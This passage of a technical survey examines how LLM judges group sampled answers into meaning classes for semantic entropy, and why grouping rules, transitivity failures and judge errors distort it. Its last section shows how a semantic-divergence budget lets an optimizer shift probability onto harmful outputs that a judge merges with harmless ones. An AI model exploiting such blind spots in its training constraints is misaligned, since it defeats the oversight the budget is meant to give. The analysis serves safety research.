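The effect of changing the judge model varies widely by task. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which grades short answers by their equivalence to a reference, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 235-billion-parameter one changed judgment accuracy by 1.4% on average. The smaller judge was mostly stricter and made false splits by rejecting correct answers with less obvious wording. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge whether free dialogue answers were equivalent in content, and their kappa was only 0.38.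 The resulting groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 means identical groups. Both judges are small models, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

Scoring tests show the same range of agreement. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial exams, used Claude Opus 5.5 to regrade its free-text answers. The new scores correlated at 0.94 with the original ones and left the ranking of the models unchanged. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 as judges and found a kappa of 0.82 on objective tasks but 0.25 on summaries. Judges seem to disagree little when they have a definite reference answer. They often have to sort outputs into meaning classes without one, and the choice of judge can then change the classes considerably.

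### The greedy algorithm

Semantic entropy turns pairwise verdicts into classes with a greedy algorithm, meaning one that makes each assignment as it goes and never revises it. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) sets it out line by line:

1. Put the first answer in a class of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing class, testing entailment in both directions with the question as context.
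3. If both tests return "entailment", add the answer to that class. Otherwise, try the next class.
4. If no class matches, open a new class with this answer as its first member.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no answers remain.

Comparing only with the first member saves work. If ten answers all fall in one class, the algorithm makes 9 comparisons, or 18 classifier runs. If all ten differ, it makes 45 comparisons, the same as checking every pair. *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses a variant that completes one class at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and stores each verdict so that later runs reuse it, even if it was wrong.

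Comparing a new answer with only the first member of each class is enough if the verdicts form a true equivalence relation, because an answer that matches one member must then match them all. Without transitivity, the resulting classes depend on which answer comes first.

The order in which answers are compared can change the classes even when the judge's verdicts stay the same. For example, a judge that accepts small differences might match answer A, "about 300", with B, "about 310", and B with C, "about 320", but not A with C. In the order A, B, C, answer A opens a class and B joins it. The algorithm compares C only with A, finds no match and opens a second class. The classes are {A, B} and {C}, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.637 nats. In the order B, A, C, answer B opens a class and both of the others match it, so there is one class and the entropy is zero.

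Of the six possible orders, the two that start with B give a semantic entropy of zero and the other four give 0.637. The order depends only on when the model happened to produce each sample, so the difference is noise. It can determine whether a system raises an alarm, because zero entropy is the strongest possible sign of consistency.

A semantic divergence budget would have the same problem. Suppose the base distribution gives A, B and C a third each, and training makes the model answer C every time. The semantic divergence is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, if the classes are {A, B} and {C}. It is 0.41 nats if they are {A} and {B, C}, and zero if all three answers share a class. The same change in behaviour could therefore exceed the budget or use none of it, depending on the order in which someone listed the answers.

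### How often transitivity fails

In *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, Wu and Last (2025) tested four entailment classifiers for conflicts among their own labels. They took premise–hypothesis pairs from standard datasets and replaced one word of each hypothesis with an antonym. In some cases, a classifier still labeled the original and edited hypotheses as entailing each other, which means it treated them as equivalent. If it labels the premise as entailing the original hypothesis, it should then label the premise as entailing the edited one too. The test needs no human labels because it checks only whether a classifier's labels are consistent with each other.

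The labels broke this rule in 6% to 10% of cases on MNLI, the dataset used to fine-tune the models, and in 5% to 19% on SNLI. DeBERTa, the model family commonly used for semantic entropy, was near the low end at about 6% on both. The rates on ANLI, a harder dataset, ranged from 0% to 50%, but ANLI supplied only 801 edited sentences before any filtering, so the extreme values probably come from a few cases.

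This is close to what the greedy algorithm requires, but the link from premise to hypothesis runs in only one direction, whereas every link in a chain of equivalent answers must hold both ways. Antonym swaps are also deliberately difficult, so ordinary answers to one question may cause fewer conflicts. The experiment does show a classifier treating two sentences as interchangeable and then labelling them differently against a third. This kind of failure makes the first member of a class a poor stand-in for the rest.

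For LLM judges, the nearest evidence comes from comparisons of quality. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted preference cycles and "equivalence contradictions", in which A ties with B and B with C but A and C don't tie. Among sets of four answers, 7% contained at least one of these conflicts with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 12% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama 3.2 3B. For sets of five, the figures were 15%, 24% and 55%. Most of the conflicts involved ties.

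A tie in that experiment means equal quality, but the protocol also creates some artificial ties. Wang and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie whenever the two verdicts differ, so some ties come from position bias rather than from similarity between the answers. One remedy is to add up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders and pick the outcome with the largest total. This cut the conflict rate for Llama 3.1 70B on sets of five from 15% to 4%. An equivalence judge's probabilities of "same" could be combined across both orders in a similar way. The paper's other remedy, breaking ties, wouldn't suit an equivalence judge, because there a tie corresponds to "same", which is a verdict the judge must be able to give.

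*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) shows that a judge's preferences can be inconsistent on many documents even when the average rate of inconsistency is low. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Yet 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% averages about one cycle for every two documents. The cycles were also concentrated in certain documents. When Mistral Small judged coherence, half the documents had no cycles, but 30% of the triples in the worst document were cyclic, more than the 25% expected from random verdicts.

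Equivalence verdicts have no direction, so they can't form preference cycles, but the same calculation applies to intransitive triples, in which a judge equates A with B and B with C but not A with C. Ten sampled answers make 120 triples. If 1% of triples were intransitive, independently of each other, about 70% of sets of ten answers would contain at least one. Real conflicts cluster, so the true share would be lower, and questions on which all the answers plainly agree would have none. Conflicts should be most common where answers are nearly but not quite alike, which is also where the entropy is most sensitive to how the answers are grouped into classes.

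None of these experiments measures how often an LLM judges A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A to C. Measuring this would require only the LLM's verdicts on every pair in a set of answers.

### Other ways to form classes

Order stops mattering if the judge checks every pair and a fixed rule then turns the full set of verdicts into classes. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in preference judging, where rankings changed with the choice of a single baseline model that the judge compared with all others. Comparing every pair of models instead raised the rank correlation with a large human-voted leaderboard from 95.0% to 96.4%. The first member of a meaning class has the same role as that baseline, and checking all pairs removes its special status. For ten answers, this takes 45 comparisons, or 90 classifier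 runs.

Checking all pairs reveals conflicts but doesn't resolve them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how incoherent a set of preferences is by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make a consistent ranking. The same measure works for equivalence. In the example with A, B and C, only one verdict has to change, but it could be any of the three. Accepting A and C as equivalent puts all three in one class, while rejecting the match between A and B leaves A on its own, and rejecting the match between B and C leaves C on its own. The verdicts alone can't show which change is right, so any rule for choosing has to favour either merging or splitting.

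The **connected components** rule links every two answers that match and puts all answers connected by a chain of links into one class. *VISTA* (2026) forms its classes this way from entailment checks on all pairs. In the example, A and C share a class because both connect to B. The rule leans towards merging, since one false match is enough to join two whole classes. If ten answers really form two groups of five, 25 pairs cross the groups, so an independent false-match rate of 2% per pair would join the groups about 40% of the time. Under the greedy algorithm, a single false match between such groups normally misplaces just one answer.

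The prompt in *VISTA* strengthens this tendency by telling the judge to ignore differences in level of detail, so the judge might well match an exact date with a bare year. *HEDGE* (2025) also merges answers along chains of mutual entailment, but filters out contradictions to keep opposites apart. Its embedding-based alternative links two answers if their similarity passes a threshold or if one is among the other's nearest neighbours. An answer unlike all the others still has a nearest neighbour, so it joins a class anyway, which is a serious drawback when that answer is the one that matters.

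Requiring every class to be a **clique**, a set in which every pair matches, tends to split groups. If B matches both A and C but A and C don't match each other, A and C can't share a class, and the rule needs a way to choose which one B joins. A single missed match is enough to split a group of equivalent answers. Five equivalent answers make ten pairs, so a judge that independently misses 5% of true matches will split the group about 40% of the time. Connected components would almost always keep these five together, because the remaining matches still link them.

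**Probabilistic clustering** replaces the yes-or-no match with a score. Kaur and colleagues average this score over all members of a class. They attribute some of the irrelevant answers they saw in classes to comparison with a single member. An answer joins the class with the highest average unless the score for opening a new class, α/(α + k), is higher. Here k is the number of existing classes, and α is 0.5 in their experiments. The new-class score is 0.33 with one existing class, 0.20 with two and 0.14 with three, so a later answer can join a class on quite weak evidence, which favours merging.

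The result of this method still depends on the order of the answers. If each match in the example scores 1 and each mismatch scores 0, then in the order A, B, C, answer C averages 0.5 against the class {A, B}. This exceeds the threshold of 0.33, so all three answers go into one class. In the order A, C, B, answer C doesn't match A, so it starts a second class before B is considered. Four of the six orders give one class, compared with two under the greedy algorithm.

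Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, group answers in four steps. They first merge identical answers, then pairs whose embeddings have a cosine above 0.92, and then pairs with a high enough entailment score. These three steps can only merge. The fourth tries splitting or merging borderline pairs and keeps a change if it improves a score that rewards similarity within classes and contradiction between them. With this grouping, the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.83 to 0.87 on trivia questions and from 0.61 to 0.73 on questions with a supporting passage. In their full method, the fourth step added 0.005 to 0.022 to AUROC. These gains show that grouping affects error detection, but they don't prove that the classes match meanings more closely.

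**Graph kernels** don't use classes. A kernel assigns every two answers a similarity based on all the paths of links between them, much as heat spreads through a network. An entropy computed from all the similarities then measures how spread out the answers are. With a standard heat kernel and a spreading time of 1, three answers that all match have an entropy of 0.37 nats, and two matching answers plus an unrelated one have 0.89. The chain from A through B to C has an intermediate entropy of 0.71, regardless of the order of the answers. This suits a measure of uncertainty, since the chain is an intermediate case. But the method doesn't directly supply a semantic divergence budget, which needs classes to add up probabilities over.

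| Rule | Result when A matches B, B matches C, and A does not match C | Depends on order | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, first member only | One class in 2 of 6 orders, otherwise two | Yes | Either, by chance |
| Connected components | One class | No | Merging |
| Cliques | Two classes, with B in either | Only if order decides where B goes | Splitting |
| Averaging over members (Kaur and colleagues) | One class in 4 of 6 orders, otherwise two | Yes | Merging |
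| Graph kernel | No classes; an intermediate entropy | No | Neither |

There is little direct evidence on which rule comes closest to human groupings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares greedy entailment with an LLM judge, greedy entailment with a classifier judge, and a method that groups nearby embeddings. None of the three agrees best with a person's groupings on every measure.

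Since no rule is clearly best, it is useful to run two opposed rules on the same verdicts and compare the results. Every clique lies inside one connected component, and merging classes never raises entropy or KL divergence, so connected components never give a higher semantic entropy or semantic divergence than cliques do. In the example, the two rules give entropies of 0 and 0.637 nats. A wide gap means that the result depends mainly on how the rule settles conflicts between verdicts. A narrow gap means that the verdicts are consistent with one another, but they can be transitive and still wrong, as when a judge always treats 5 mg and 50 mg as the same dose.

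## How often judges agree with people, and which differences they miss

Checking a judge's verdicts requires an independent source of truth, usually human labels, though for computer programs it can be the result of running the code. In published comparisons, agreement between judges and people ranges from 84% to 94%, but these figures measure different things and come from short answers to questions. They also provide little information about which differences judges miss.

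### Comparisons with human labels

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* reports the largest comparison. Its dataset, POTATO, has 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini itself and a DeBERTa classifier that did not see the questions, then grouped the same answers by bidirectional entailment.

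The main score, pairwise agreement, is the share of answer pairs that the judge and the person either both put in one class or both split between two. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs. On questions where the person found more than one meaning, average agreement was 0.84 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.85 for the classifier.

Two groupings can agree on most pairs of answers even when they have little in common overall. The same paper also grouped the answers by embedding similarity, and with the loosest threshold the normalized mutual information with the person's groupings was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 means one grouping gives no information about the other and 1 means they are identical. Pairwise agreement was still 0.66, probably because one answer dominated many of the questions, so merging nearly everything was right for most pairs. A pairwise score of 0.84 is about halfway from this crude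 method to perfect agreement. The two entailment judges also differed more in mutual information than in pairwise agreement, with GPT-4o-mini at 0.72 and the classifier at 0.64.

For questions whose answers all share one meaning, pairwise agreement was 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.89 for the classifier, but these figures are harder to trust. The only possible error on these questions is a false split, so a looser embedding threshold should raise agreement. Yet the paper's loosest threshold gives lower agreement than the next loosest (0.76 against 0.80), so something else may be affecting this part of the comparison.

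In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) audited how a large DeBERTa classifier grouped answers by meaning. Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, ten times each, and the classifier grouped the ten answers to each question. Claude 4.5 checked whether each group held only equivalent answers and whether different groups had different meanings. A person then reviewed Claude's annotations.

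The clustering accuracy was 94%. Lamb and colleagues don't define the unit, but with 100 questions it probably means that 94 of the groupings were right. Most of the errors were false splits of refusals, in which the classifier separated replies that all meant "I don't know" when some were wordier or began with a hedge. The person started from Claude's annotations instead of labelling the answers from scratch, so they could easily have missed an error that both models made.

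The audit in *Anchor and Check* covered only pairs that the classifier had merged. The classifier, a small DeBERTa model, processed 297,463 pairs of short answers to factual questions and merged 9,812. One person labelled a random sample of 200 merged pairs and found 175 acceptable (for example, "yale" and "yale university"), 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong. The 16 wrong merges are the 8% mentioned earlier. Counting the debatable ones as wrong raises this to 12.5%.

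*Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM judge that compares answers about a dialogue with a reference answer. Ten people each labelled four answers, and the judge matched their labels on 36 of the 40 (90%). Only one person labelled each answer, so the test can't measure how often people would have agreed with one another.

A judge with 90% accuracy overall can still have a higher error rate on wrong answers. According to the judge's own scores, Llama 3.1 8B answered about a third of the questions correctly when it could see the whole dialogue. If the 40 answers had a similar mix of right and wrong, and all four errors were wrong answers marked as correct, the judge would have accepted about 15% of the wrong answers. Mohapatra and colleagues don't give this breakdown, but they describe the judge as occasionally too lenient.

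### What a pair error rate means for a whole grouping

Ten answers make 45 pairs, and a grouping is completely right only if all 45 are right. If a judge is wrong on 5% of pairs and its errors are independent, it has about a 10% chance (0.95^45) of getting all 45 right, and the typical grouping would contain two or three wrong pairs. At an error rate of 1%, about 64% of groupings would be completely right. Raising that to 94% would require an error rate of about 0.14%.

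In practice, a judge's errors are not independent, mainly because the answering model repeats its answers. Suppose five of the ten answers give a dose of 5 mg and the other five give 50 mg. The 25 pairs with one answer of each kind all pose the same problem, so a judge will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it can tell the two doses apart.

Errors also cluster by question. In the audit by Lamb and colleagues, they were concentrated on questions the model declined to answer. Explanations of why something happened overlap in part, so they are harder to compare than answers that give a year.

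The result changes a great deal when errors cluster. If every faulty grouping has 25 wrong pairs, an average error rate of 5% per pair means that only 9% of groupings contain an error. The same pair error rate is therefore compatible with 10% or 91% of groupings being completely right, so finding the actual share requires counting the correct groupings directly.

The grouping algorithm can also turn one mistake by the judge into many wrong pairs. POTATO has 100 answers per question, and its pairwise agreement is measured on the finished groups rather than on the judge's separate verdicts. If two different answers occur 50 times each and the judge can't distinguish them, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong. A few such mistakes could account for much of the gap between 0.84 and 1.

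### Why the published figures do not contradict one another

| Comparison | What it counts | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* | Pairs within finished groupings | 131 questions with 100 answers each | 0.84 to 0.85 agreement where several meanings occur |
| Lamb and colleagues | Apparently whole groupings | 100 questions with 10 answers each | 94% right |
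| *Anchor and Check* | Merged pairs only | 200 of 9,812 merges | 8% clearly wrong |
| Mohapatra and colleagues | Single answers against a reference | 40 answers | 90% agreement |

The same errors could give very different figures depending on how agreement is measured. Suppose a judge groups ten answers to each of 100 questions and makes six mistakes, each on a different question and each separating one refusal from nine other refusals. It gets 94% of the groupings right. Each mistake affects nine pairs, so 54 of the 4,500 pairs are wrong and pairwise agreement is 98.8%. An audit of only the answers it merged would find no errors, because all six mistakes are splits.

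The denominator matters just as much in *Anchor and Check*. If 8% of all 9,812 merges were wrong, there would be about 785 wrong merges, or 0.26% of the 297,463 pairs that the classifier processed. The 8% figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust a merge, because the 0.26% figure measures how often a random pair is wrongly merged.

Neither percentage covers false splits. The classifier kept 287,651 pairs apart, and nobody audited them. If 1% of those pairs were equivalent, there would be almost 2,900 false splits, more than three times the estimated number of wrong merges.

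The samples differ in difficulty too. The POTATO questions invite many different correct answers, which the judge must sort into groups. Most Natural Questions items have a single short answer, and a model that answers correctly tends to repeat it in nearly the same words, so ten such answers are easy to group. The classifier in *Anchor and Check* is also much smaller than the one Lamb and colleagues used.

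An accuracy figure measured for one judge can therefore mislead when it is cited for another. Matta and colleagues defend their own grouping step by citing the 94% from an audit by Lamb and colleagues, which they describe as the accuracy of an LLM judge. The judge in that audit was an entailment classifier, and the language model was one of the auditors. Matta and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B on different questions. It reads one response at a time and either assigns it to an existing short label or writes a new one. They also exclude refusals, the main source of error in the original audit. Given these differences, their judge's accuracy could be higher or lower than 94%.

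### Better agreement may not improve the final measure

Even a fairly accurate judge may not help the method that uses it. *Anchor and Check* first grouped short answers by exact match, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and then repeated the experiment with the entailment classifier. At least 87% of the classifier's audited merges were acceptable, but using it lowered AUROC by 0.011 to 0.026 for every method based on agreement between answers. For semantic entropy with five samples, AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.808.

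The wrong merges may be responsible, but the paper doesn't test this. It notes that a wrong merge affects some methods more than others. If a method only checks whether other answers match one fixed answer, a wrong merge between two of the others does no harm. But if a method calculates entropy, the same merge can change the size of several classes. Another possibility is that differences in wording carry some information about whether a model knows an answer, in which case even correct merges would discard that information.

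A poor judge can also appear to give a good measurement. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* shows that semantic entropy from ten samples is usually too low, because they miss some of the rarer meanings. The judge's false splits raise the entropy, so the two errors can partly cancel. An entropy close to the true value is therefore not evidence that the judge's verdicts are right.

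### Names, attributes and relations

The errors in these audits often involve two answers of the same type that differ in one identifying detail. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of a question about what is on the table, where the judge may accept "red bottle" for the reference answer "blue bottle" because both are bottles. Ten of the 16 wrong merges in *Anchor and Check* joined different proper names. One pair was "bagpuss" and "casper", a cloth cat and a cartoon ghost from children's television. Another was "kiwano" and "kiwi", different fruits with similar names.

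Ignoring a colour is a particular problem in the test that Mohapatra and colleagues built. Its dialogues deliberately contain several objects of the same kind, such as sofas in different rooms, and many questions ask for an attribute of one of them. A judge that accepts any sofa ignores the detail that shows whether the model followed the dialogue.

Relations between objects raise the same difficulty. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a text-only model questions an image model that is often wrong. The image model answers each question several times, and an LLM judge counts how many answers are equivalent to a randomly chosen one. The text-only model then receives that answer, with the count as a sign of its reliability. In one example, three of five answers place a woman behind a man when she is beside him.

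Suppose the other two answers had been "beside", and the judge had treated the two positions as equivalent. This false merge would have raised the count from three to five. The text-only model would then have received unanimous support for a wrong answer, with no sign of the image model's uncertainty.

### Numbers and units

A small change to the text of a quantity can greatly change its meaning. For example, "5 mg" is a thousand times as much as "5 mcg", though the two differ by only one letter. Equivalent quantities can also look different, and the hand-written rules mentioned earlier wrongly treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different.

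Comparing numbers in code avoids some of these errors and makes the comparison rule visible and repeatable, but someone still has to choose the right rule. For arithmetic problems, *Anchor and Check* extracts the number from each answer and accepts a difference of at most one part in a million, so it doesn't rely on a language model to tell 5 from 50. It also strips units before comparing, which is harmless in a school exercise where the question fixes the unit, but would treat 5 mg and 5 g as equal in a prescription.

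### Negation

Entailment classifiers learn a separate label for contradiction, so they should handle a plain "not" better than embeddings do. But in the test by Wu and Last described earlier, some classifiers treated a sentence as equivalent to a version with one word replaced by its antonym.

Negation is harder to judge when it applies to only part of a claim. "The trial did not show that the drug is unsafe" and "The trial showed that the drug is safe" sound alike, but if the trial was too small to show anything, the first is true and the second is false. To tell them apart, a judge has to work out what the "not" applies to, which a person reading quickly can also get wrong.

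### Quantifiers and omitted conditions

"All the patients recovered" entails "Most of the patients recovered", but not the reverse. As with a full date and the year alone, a strict rule treats the two statements as different, while a loose rule treats them as equivalent and so hides any patients who did not recover.

The same applies to conditions. "You can drink alcohol with this medicine" entails "You can drink alcohol with this medicine if your liver is healthy", because whatever holds for everyone holds for people with healthy livers. The entailment holds in only one direction, so a loose rule merges these two as well. Instructions to ignore differences in level of detail, like those in *VISTA*, add to the risk because the judge has to decide whether a condition is a detail, and this condition is the most important part of the sentence for somebody with liver disease.

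### Order of steps

Chemistry students learn to add acid to water, because adding water to concentrated acid can make it boil and spatter. "Add the acid to the water" and "Add the water to the acid" contain the same words, so they match perfectly on a score that counts shared words, and their embeddings may be very similar. Checking whether one entails the other is little help either, because entailment has no clear meaning for commands.

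In longer procedures, the order of some steps doesn't matter. A recipe is the same whether the cook chops the onions or the carrots first, but it changes if the cook adds the eggs after baking instead of before. Judging equivalence therefore requires working out which steps depend on others. None of the four comparisons above gives an error rate for instructions like these.

### Long texts that differ in one clause

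Two 40-sentence medical summaries may be identical except for one dose. If a judge assesses their overall similarity, the 39 matching sentences can outweigh the one with the different dose. The same judge might easily catch the difference if it compared only the two sentences that differ.

Splitting each text into separate claims and comparing them one by one makes differences easier to find, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose two texts make the same 40 claims in different words, and the judge wrongly reports a difference on 1% of claims, with each error independent of the others. The judge will match all 40 claims only about 67% of the time, so about a third of such pairs will be put in different classes. At an error rate of 5%, it will match all 40 only about 13% of the time.

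Tolerating one or two reported differences would reduce these false splits, but it would also let through the summary with the wrong dose. The alternative is to weigh differences by importance, so that a changed dose counts and a changed greeting doesn't. That requires judging what the text is for, which the entailment labels don't cover.

### Programs, where running the code can supply the answer

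Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. A single input on which their outputs differ proves they are not equivalent, whatever a judge or a person thinks. Matching outputs on a thousand inputs do not prove equivalence, because the programs may still differ on an input nobody tried, such as an empty list.

*EquiBench* (2025), by Wei, Cao and colleagues, tests how well language models judge whether two programs are equivalent. It has 2,400 program pairs in six categories. Many pairs were produced with compiler techniques, which makes their labels more certain than a few test runs would. In the two hardest categories, the best of 19 models scored 64% and 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Models have become much better at programming since then, so these results are probably out of date.

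Models may keep making the same kind of error even as their error rates change. Wei and colleagues found that models often relied on how similar two programs looked, which can mislead them in both directions. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" alters one symbol but can make a loop run once too often. Two sorting programs that use different methods may share hardly any code and still always give the same output. Ordinary text has the same two problems, but it can't be run to check, so a reader has to judge whether two passages mean the same thing.

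### What average accuracy leaves out

Average accuracy weights each kind of difference by how often it occurs in the sample. Suppose one pair in a thousand differs only in a dose, and a judge misses every such difference. Its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. A random audit of 200 pairs would have only an 18% chance of including such a pair, so the judge would score well on most audits of that size without being tested on doses.

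A judge that can choose among several grades, such as "equivalent", "slightly different" and "substantially different", can also have high overall accuracy without ever using one of them. If 2% of pairs belong in the last grade, never using it lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. A judge that makes occasional errors in every grade could have the same overall accuracy. A table of each judge's verdicts for each true grade would show which one never uses the last grade.

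**Minimal pairs** measure such gaps more directly. A minimal pair is two texts that are identical except for one change, such as a dose, a "not" or the order of two steps, so the judge can succeed only by noticing that change. The test also needs pairs that differ in wording but not in meaning, since otherwise a judge that always answered "different" would get a perfect score. Reporting results separately for each kind of change shows which kinds the judge misses. For instance, it might catch 99% of changed names but only 70% of changed conditions.

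Average accuracy is still useful when errors matter in proportion to how often they occur. Someone comparing the diversity of two models on similar questions can tolerate a judge that is wrong on 5% of pairs, as long as it errs about equally on both models' outputs. An error rate measured on a model's ordinary outputs is also a reasonable estimate of the rate on more outputs of the same kind from that model.

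That forecast fails when the mix of outputs changes. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of ordinary pairs and always wrong on one rare kind. If the rare kind makes up 0.1% of pairs, the judge's overall accuracy is 94.9%. If that share grows to 20%, overall accuracy drops to 76%, although the judge hasn't changed. New users who ask different questions could cause such a shift, and so could training that rewards the outputs the judge gets wrong.

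## What a limit on semantic divergence leaves an optimizer free to do

A limit on semantic divergence doesn't restrict shifts in probability between outputs in the same meaning class. If the judge wrongly puts a harmful output in the same class as a harmless one, an optimizer can replace the harmless output with the harmful one without increasing the measured divergence. Standard results about KL divergence show how much freedom this gives the optimizer.

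### Movement between classes and inside them

The chain rule for KL divergence compares two distributions in stages. As *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states it, one first compares a single variable and then compares the other variable conditioned on the first. Take the meaning class c as the variable to compare first and the exact text as the other. Write P for the trained model's distribution and Q for the base distribution. If every text belongs to exactly one class, then

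KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln [P(c)/Q(c)] + Σ P(c) · KL(P(·|c)‖Q(·|c))

The left side is the token-level divergence. The sum with the logarithm on the right is the semantic divergence, and the other sum is the average divergence within classes, weighted by how often the trained model uses each class. Mu and colleagues derive the same identity for agents whose outputs decode to actions.

An invented example shows what the semantic divergence leaves out. A user asks an assistant to archive some records. Output y1 copies the records to the archive and then deletes the originals. Output y2 deletes the originals before trying to copy them, so the records are lost. A judge that overlooks the order of steps puts both outputs in one class, "archive the records". The base model produces y1 with probability 0.49, y2 with probability 0.01, and all other outputs with a combined probability of 0.5.

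Suppose training moves all of the class's probability to y2, so that y1 has probability 0, y2 has 0.5 and the rest is unchanged. The class still has probability 0.5, so the semantic divergence is zero. The token-level divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.96 nats, all of it inside the class. If the base probability of y2 were one in a million and y1 had the rest of the class's probability, the same move would have a token-level divergence of about 6.6 nats, and the semantic divergence would still be zero.

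MAUVE, an older score analyzed by Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, has a similar blind spot. It represents each text by one vector, sorts the vectors into clusters and compares how often two sources of text fall in each cluster. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, replaced random tokens near the beginning of texts and found that MAUVE did not detect the damage. They attribute this to the vector, which came from the end of the text and was insensitive to earlier changes. The clusters can't separate texts with similar vectors, and meaning classes have the same limitation with outputs that a judge treats as equivalent.

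### The optimizer's best response

A limit on semantic divergence doesn't restrict how probability is distributed within a class, so an optimizer does best by giving all of a class's probability to the member with the highest reward. It can then use the allowed divergence to move probability towards classes whose best members score highest. In the archive example, a reward for emptying the original folder quickly would be higher for y2, because deletion comes first in y2. The optimizer would replace y1 with y2 before using any of the allowed divergence.

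The difference is clearest when training subtracts τ times the divergence from the reward. With a token-level penalty, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to Q(y) exp(r(y)/τ), where r(y) is its reward, so a text that was rare in the base model needs a higher reward to become as likely as a common one. With a semantic penalty, the best policy gives each class a probability proportional to Q(c) exp(m(c)/τ), where m(c) is the highest reward in the class, and produces only the member that earns that reward, however rare it was in the base model.

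Suppose y2 earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and τ is 0.5. The token-level optimum raises the probability of y2 from 1% to about 7%, while the semantic optimum raises it to about 88%.

According to Mu and colleagues, differences between texts in a class can safely be ignored if all of the texts have the same reward and consequences. The policy then gains nothing by changing the mix of wordings, so a token-level penalty would keep the base model's mix inside each class, and the problem reduces exactly to an optimization over classes. Their agents meet the condition on consequences because the decoder defines the classes. A model judge can wrongly merge outputs that have different consequences. Even a correct merge can join outputs with different rewards, for example when a reward model prefers longer answers.

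This also weakens a reassuring result about token-level penalties. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards that equal true usefulness plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. If the tail is light, optimal policies under weaker KL penalties are highly useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed.

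The light-tailed result depends on extreme errors being so improbable in the base model that an optimizer must diverge a lot to reach them. A semantic penalty removes that protection within a class of equivalent texts. Errors that follow a bell curve are light-tailed but have no upper limit, so a large enough class will contain some text with a very large error, and the optimizer can move to that text without adding any semantic divergence.

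An optimizer still has to find y2, and reinforcement learning strengthens only outputs that the policy samples. If y2 has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including it. A training run may therefore fall well short of the best response that the budget permits.

### How likely a bad output can become

A budget is often meant to guarantee that something bad stays rare. Let q be the base probability of a bad event and p its probability after training. Sorting all outputs into "bad" and "not bad" is a form of coarse-graining, so it can't increase KL divergence (a result known as the data processing inequality). Any policy within a token-level budget of ε nats must therefore satisfy

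p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ ε

Under a semantic budget, this inequality applies only to events made up of whole classes. The budget therefore limits a bad event's probability only by limiting that of the union of all classes containing at least one bad output. In the bound, q is the base probability of that whole union, including its harmless members. An optimizer can reach the bound by scaling up the union's probability and moving all of it onto the bad outputs.

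In the archive example, y2 has a base probability of 0.01, and its semantic class has a base probability of 0.5. With a budget of 0.1 nats, y2 can reach a probability of about 0.08 under a token-level limit and about 0.72 under a semantic one. The table gives the highest probability y2 can reach under other budgets, including when y2's base probability is one in a million and its class still has 0.5.

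| Budget | Token-level limit, y2 starts at 1 in 100 | Token-level limit, y2 starts at 1 in a million | Semantic limit, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1% | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| 0.5 nats | 22% | 5.1% | 95% |

Tightening a semantic budget can't bring the figure below 50%, because the optimizer can reach 50% without using any of the budget. Even a budget of zero permits any outcome that rearrangement within semantic equivalence classes can produce.

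The union can also be much larger than one class. Suppose a judge ignores tone, and every class contains a contemptuous version of its answer. The union then covers all outputs and q is 1, so the semantic budget does not limit contempt. Training could make every reply contemptuous with zero semantic divergence, even if the base model was contemptuous in only one of 10,000 replies.

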